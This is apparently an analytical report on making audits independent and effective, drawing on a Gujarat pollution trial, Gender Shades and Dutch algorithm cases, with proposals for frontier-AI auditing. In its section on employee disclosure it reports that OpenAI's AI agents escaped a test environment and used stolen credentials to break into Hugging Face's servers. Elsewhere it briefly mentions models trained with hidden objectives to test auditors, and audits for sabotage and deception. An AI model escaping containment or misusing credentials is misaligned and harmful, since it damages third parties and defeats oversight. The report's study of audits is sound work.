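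Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The result therefore wasn't due to better firms joining the new system. How honestly the firms reported depended on how they were hired, paid and checked.

Plants also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which account for part of the gap, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, and the rise was not statistically significant. Duflo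 and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to cut pollution.

The trial tested all four features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the features depend on one another. For example, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings.

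Gujarat later adopted only part of the system. The regulator's leaders approved the changes, but a court also had to agree, so random assignment and fixed fees did not start until three years later, in January 2015. As of 2019 the state still had no on-site re-checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which supported the trial. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. The trial therefore doesn't show how well Gujarat's current system works. Two other states considered similar reforms but did not adopt them.

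### Which features would work for AI?

The re-checks worked because a second person could measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI audits could be re-checked the same way. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the original records, or have new experts regrade a random 20% of a chatbot's answers. Many firms have the statistical skills for this, so a regulator could assign them to audits at random and pay them from a pooled fund.

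There is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is very unlikely to sabotage its developer, so if two skilled auditors disagree, no measurement can show which of them is wrong. An accuracy bonus would reward each auditor for guessing the other's opinion. A second team could still confirm that the first ran the tests it described and that its records support its conclusions. This would catch invented evidence, but not a mistake that both teams made.

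Another way to check auditors is to give them a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether an inspector reports it. Researchers did much the same with AI when they trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. A regulator could include such models among those an auditor examines. An auditor that missed the planted flaws would lose credibility, but finding them wouldn't guarantee that it could find flaws that arise by accident.

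Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to take the same measurements. Specialists in frontier AI are less interchangeable, so under a lottery, a team that studies biological weapons might have to look for deceptive behaviour.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on the audits. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of the plants that submitted audits. Without that threat, truthful reports might have reduced pollution much less. Many AI audits are not backed by any comparable authority.

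### Who should pay and choose?

Financial auditing shows how fees and advisory work can together compromise an auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had criticised the accounts, and it was also auditing work it had helped to design.

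The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect the auditors. But companies still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found superficial, box-ticking work. Brundage and colleagues also point to Wirecard, a German payments company, as a later scandal in which dependence on clients distorted an auditor's incentives.

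Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, a pattern that different methods alone would not easily explain.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should never depend on its findings, a rule that Illinois has adopted for frontier audits. They add that this rule is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They discuss several other ways to pay auditors.

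| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Money is available without a new institution | The auditor may soften findings to keep the client |
| A levy on the industry | No single company can cut off an auditor's income | Someone needs the authority to collect and share out the money |
| A fund run by a regulator | The regulator can also assign auditors | The regulator needs expertise and protection from political pressure |
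| Insurers | Underestimating the risk costs them money | They may exclude a risk or care only about insured losses |
| Philanthropists | The auditor doesn't need the company's fees | Funding can end, and the company still controls access |

Who pays for an audit and who chooses the auditor are separate decisions. A company could pay the whole cost into a fund while a regulator chose the auditor. But if a levy funded the audit and the company could pick its auditor from a list, it might still choose the most lenient one.

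A small levy could raise enough for basic audits. A levy of 0.1% of annual revenue would raise $500,000 from a developer with revenue of $500 million, which is within the estimated price range of an AAL-1 audit. The same levy on $10 billion would raise $10 million, enough for several deeper audits. Companies might reasonably object to paying for one another's audits, but pooling the money prevents any one of them from controlling it.

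Brundage and colleagues give particular attention to having regulators or insurers pay for audits, because both have more reason than the developer to want an accurate assessment. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which insures AI agents. The argument for insurers is strong for ordinary losses that they expect to pay, but weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns.

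Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need the developer's fees, but they still depend on the developer for access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of losing this access may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions even when no one asks them to. A contract that guarantees access for several years would reduce this pressure if the developer couldn't cancel it after an unfavourable report.

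Limiting an auditor's dependence on each client would also help, but frontier AI has few potential clients. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other work.

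They don't recommend any one system, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They want research to begin urgently and to make progress by the end of 2026. For hiring tools, the Gujarat trial justifies trying random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together. For frontier developers, a regulator could start by approving each developer's choice of auditor and requiring the developer to pay into a fund.

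### Would accreditation help?

Desai wants to fill the gap that the White House accord left with minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of auditors' work. She also recommends accreditation, where appropriate, as a further check that an auditor is competent and impartial.

Schellman, the firm she heads, sells accredited AI assurance, but the proposal is still reasonable. An accreditation body could refuse to approve auditors who had recently helped design the controls they would audit, which would address the conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had. It could also check whether the evidence in past audits supported their conclusions.

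Accreditation cannot remove an auditor's incentive to please the client. Gujarat's auditors were officially certified and still filed false reports. Expensive requirements could also exclude small nonprofits and university groups, some of which have fewer commercial ties than the large firms. Brundage and colleagues propose different grades of accreditation and specialist endorsements, which would let a small group qualify for the work it does best. They also want an oversight body that can withdraw accreditation. That threat would be more credible if the body regularly repeated part of an auditor's work.

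### Can employees speak freely?

Auditors often depend on employees to tell them which documents to request or which official accounts are wrong, but employees may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, some Boeing employees represented the US aviation regulator in certifying the company's own aircraft. Brundage and colleagues report internal surveys in which 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

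A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised similar worries about AI companies. Three months earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

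After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no more specific reason.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the investigation, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

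In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that conduct that was normal a month earlier had become grounds for dismissal. They say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and unsure of the rules for working with outside organisations.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts might be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator. OpenAI still works with METR, which it chose as an embedded assessor in November. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less to an auditor.

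A developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing with the auditor beforehand on what employees may disclose. It could also promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules, and let auditors interview staff without managers present. Brundage and colleagues also support protected channels for whistleblowers. Written rules would protect companies too, because staff would know which trade secrets not to reveal.

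### Experts with ties to the companies

The people best able to audit advanced AI have often worked for its developers, and some still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist evaluation organisations employed only a few hundred people working full-time on frontier AI. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave independent auditors who miss serious problems.

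People also move from evaluators to developers. Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Such moves bring outside experience to developers, and nothing in either career suggests a biased evaluation. But an evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at a developer has some reason not to offend it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period before anyone moves, in either direction, between an auditor and a company it audits.

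When experts are scarce, the strictness of conflict-of-interest rules greatly affects how many of them can work on an audit. Suppose 300 people can do this work, including 40 who recently left each of three developers. Barring all 120 from every audit would leave 180 people, while barring them only from auditing their former employer would leave 260 for each developer. But under the narrower rule, someone who owns shares in one developer could audit its rival and might benefit from a harsh report.

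Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of the company could work on a narrow technical question under an independent lead auditor. Desai similarly argues that an audit team needs both an understanding of models and experience in judging evidence and controls, but that no one person needs to have both.

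A lead auditor who can't follow the technical work may simply sign what the former employee wrote. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to put their names to the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. An auditor could also have a second specialist with no ties to the company check a sample of the technical work. This would take far fewer independent experts than staffing the whole audit with them.

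## Do audits change the systems they examine?

Some AI audits have led a company to repair its product or an authority to stop using one, but nobody knows how often this happens. Even a competent, independent auditor whose findings are right can be ignored. In the best-documented repair, three companies reduced their face-analysis software's error rates for darker-skinned women after a 2018 audit, two of them by more than 85%.

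Suppose an audit finds that a hiring tool overlooks qualified women. The vendor might retrain the tool so that it overlooks fewer. An employer might stop using it, or use it only to find extra people to interview and never to reject anyone. Or the vendor might publish fairness principles and leave the tool as it was. One audit can have several of these outcomes, but applicants benefit directly only from changes to the tool or its use.

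### Why cause is hard to show

AI products change whether or not anyone audits them. Suppose an audited tool's miss rate falls from 20% to 12% in the year after the audit. If similar unaudited tools went from 20% to 14% in the same year, ordinary progress probably explains six of the eight points. But the audit may have done more good than the remaining two points suggest, because the other vendors could have read it and repaired their own tools.

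Authorities also abandon systems for reasons unrelated to audits. From 2014, Dutch police had a tool that used people's gender, age and criminal record to predict who might become violent. They gave it up because they doubted it was useful and weren't sure whether officers still used it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). If someone had published a critical audit a month earlier, people could easily have concluded that it caused the decision.

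The best-known AI cases have no randomly chosen comparison group, so they give weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. A randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat found less pollution where auditors were more independent.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face as male or female and, with a dermatologist's help, as lighter-skinned or darker-skinned. In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The overall error rates were between 6% and 12%. But darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the sample, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

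The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 and published it with the companies' names two months later. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs, which nobody had shared with the companies. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
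|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance can't explain improvements this large. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is fairly direct evidence that the audit influenced them. The audit may not have been the only reason for the improvements, because by a rough calculation Microsoft's errors on everyone else also fell by about 90%, as they might have after an ordinary upgrade.

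The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker because nobody measured their products in 2017. IBM improved the least of the three named companies, and it halved its error rate. If Amazon had done the same, it would have started at 63%, which is worse than chance, so Amazon probably improved less. Kairos could have started at 45% and improved as much as IBM. The two companies were also not a neutral comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because of news that police were using its software.

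The repair was also limited to one task, guessing gender. A product could have become much better at that and still mistake one Black woman for another. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, including software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. False positives, in which this software matches two different people, were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

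In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law governing it. The announcements came during mass protests for racial equality, more than two years after the *Gender Shades* audit. Campaigners, shareholders and a senator had cited the audit in letters about the technology, so it probably contributed to the companies' decisions, but nobody can say how much.

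In the months after the audit, IBM published principles on trust and transparency, and Microsoft set up a committee on AI ethics. Such policy changes can lead to better products, but they are much weaker evidence of improvement than the second round of tests.

### Which kinds of audit have consequences?

*Gender Shades* is unusual among academic audits in having led to changes. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and found that consequences such as product changes or new policies were fairly uncommon. They searched the proceedings of seven conferences by hand, and searched two large libraries of computing papers for title words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". For the most common words, they looked only at the first 500 results. They also examined selected organisations outside universities.

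| Auditor | Usual consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Product changes, lawsuits, action by regulators | The US government made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts |
| Campaign groups | Court victories, bans, press coverage | A court stopped an algorithm from cutting disabled people's benefits in Idaho |
| Regulators | Fines and new standards | Britain fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data |
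| Law firms | Depend on the client; often confidential | The nonprofit Foxglove helped reverse an algorithm's grades for British school-leavers |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or unstated | HireVue promised changes, but only after a formal complaint |
| Academics | Often unclear | The creators of a large image dataset withdrew it |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that journalists' audits had the greatest impact, mainly because of what auditors do besides measuring. Journalists and campaigners usually name a target, publicise the harm and work with the people affected, while academics often only publish their findings. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic product audits mentioned accountability. Whether the auditor was inside or outside the company seemed to matter less than the audit's goal, scope and publicity.

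However, the review compares a broad collection of conference papers with a few well-known organisations. For journalism, it looked at two of the most prominent outlets that audit algorithms, ProPublica and The Markup, and didn't count how many of their investigations led to no changes. This evidence doesn't support the claim in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) that audits outside academia "often result in significant sanctions and changes". The review also understates the impact of academic audits, because it left out general science journals and so missed the audit of the health-care algorithm that the manufacturer then tried to repair.

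Counting both the TikTok fine and the Idaho injunction as "impact" also hides a difference between them. The fine was for how TikTok handled data, and the review contains no evidence that any algorithm became more accurate as a result. The injunction stopped a specific harm to specific people.

### Two Dutch algorithms

Two recent Dutch cases are easier to compare because in both, a public watchdog criticised an algorithm that a public body was using. One body stopped using its algorithm, and the other kept using its own.

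In 2018 the Dutch probation services started using OxRec, which estimates how likely a suspect or convict is to reoffend. They use it in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges read the resulting reports when deciding on sentences and early release, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). In 2025 the government's justice inspectorate examined how the services used such tools.

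The inspectors found that the software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everyone else, so it tended to underestimate the risk for prisoners and overestimate it for others. The weight for drug problems was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. The justice ministry's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), gives the inspectors' estimate that without the faults, OxRec would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category for reoffending in general, and about 6% for violent reoffending. The 21% isn't a rate of failed predictions, although DutchNews.nl reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". OxRec would be wrong about many people even with the right formulas.

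The probation services learned of the provisional findings in mid-2025, corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report went to parliament. The ministry states that the services paused it because of the report's conclusions, so the cause is unusually clear. State secretary van Bruggen (2026) explained in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the services took so long to pause OxRec because staff needed new working arrangements. Staff now assess risk without the algorithm and have colleagues check their work.

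The services have only paused their use of OxRec, however, and intend to use it again once they have repaired it. Four days later, the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gave its status as "In development". The ministry expected to report on progress in the autumn of 2026, but no such report seems to have appeared by early December. Three other tools, for sexual offences, stayed in use although the inspectors found that the services couldn't show they were using those responsibly either. The ministry says it can't reconstruct how staff reached their advice, so nobody can find out whether the errors led to wrong sentences.

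The Dutch benefits office has used the other algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. In May 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the national government, reported serious flaws. It worried that the office could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, such as fraud detection, because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. This is a sensitive matter in the Netherlands because an earlier scandal over childcare benefits involved ethnic profiling.

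About 19 months later, the office was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The office may have repaired some flaws without announcing it, so continued use doesn't prove that the audit had no effect. Switching the algorithm off would also have had a drawback, because it had found most of the more than 1,800 parents who had accepted the offer of help by June 2024.

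### What made the difference?

Publication clearly helped with *Gender Shades*, since each company could see how it compared with its competitors. But the Dutch probation services corrected the swapped formulas months before the public heard about them, so an audit can work without publication, at least for a while. The Court of Audit's report shows that publication is not enough on its own.

When an audit names its target, the target can less easily assume that the criticism is about someone else. Birhane and colleagues argue that specific targets and demands make a response more likely. Yet the manufacturer of the health-care algorithm worked with the auditors on a repair even though their paper didn't name the company, and the Dutch benefits office kept its algorithm despite being named.

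Diakopoulos points out that an audit only produces information, which other people have to understand and use. Somebody, not necessarily a regulator, therefore needs the power to change the system. Microsoft improved its software without an order from any authority, and the probation services paused OxRec themselves on the inspectors' advice. Legal power can also go unused, as it largely has under New York City's hiring law.

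A repeat audit is mainly useful for finding out what changed. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had all released new versions of their systems before Raji and Buolamwini tested them again, so the second test can't have caused the improvement, although the prospect of one might have. Repeated testing can also have little effect on whether users keep a system. Many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after several outside tests had found that it performed poorly.

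None of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself, so something else may matter as much. The successful audits found faults that were hard to dispute and reasonably easy to fix. Anyone could compare OxRec's formulas with the published ones, and staff could work without the tool in the meantime. The benefits office faced a vaguer complaint, about what might happen to parents' information, and would have had to give up a way of helping them. Diakopoulos similarly argues that an organisation has less room to contest an audit if it can't attack the quality of the evidence. These cases are too few to test the explanation, but it gives auditors a good reason to state exactly what is wrong and what would count as fixing it.

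Even a clear fault has to be looked for before it can be corrected. Researchers warned the justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling. The probation services kept using it because they thought there was enough scientific evidence that neighbourhood and income were relevant. The swapped formulas, in place since 2018, went uncorrected for another five years.

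### Side effects

Companies that know what auditors measure can improve their results on those measures without improving much else. In a mild example, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the *Gender Shades* test, counting only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. This shows how a company can make a result look better by choosing how to score it, but not that IBM tuned its product to pass. Meta came closer to doing that when it submitted a special version of its model to a chatbot leaderboard, although a leaderboard isn't an audit. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company tuning an AI product to a particular audit, perhaps because outsiders can seldom see why a developer made a change.

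Sincere attempts to fix the problems an audit finds can also cause harm. To address the weaknesses that *Gender Shades* exposed, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who uploaded the pictures could not have known that they would end up in a face recognition dataset. The audit had measured errors but not privacy, so a company could improve its results by using people's photographs with less regard for their privacy. More accurate face analysis can also make surveillance more effective, including surveillance of the people the software used to misclassify.

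Some organisations may drop a tool instead of having it audited. Some New York City employers gave up AI hiring tools because of the city's law requiring audits, though they may have been avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity as much as the audit. If their recruiters now read résumés without recording the reasons for their decisions, an auditor will find it harder to check for bias.

Companies can use a favourable report as advertising. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its assessments and decided what the audit would cover. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis and said the audit was too general to support any specific demand. The company later announced it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

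Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a subtler form of this problem, which they call "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, auditors check how well the system predicts it, and the choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit. This can happen without anyone lying, as when hospitals could have cited a correct report on how well the health-care algorithm predicted costs as evidence that the system was fair. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want audits to check whether the people affected can challenge a decision and reach someone with the power to change it.
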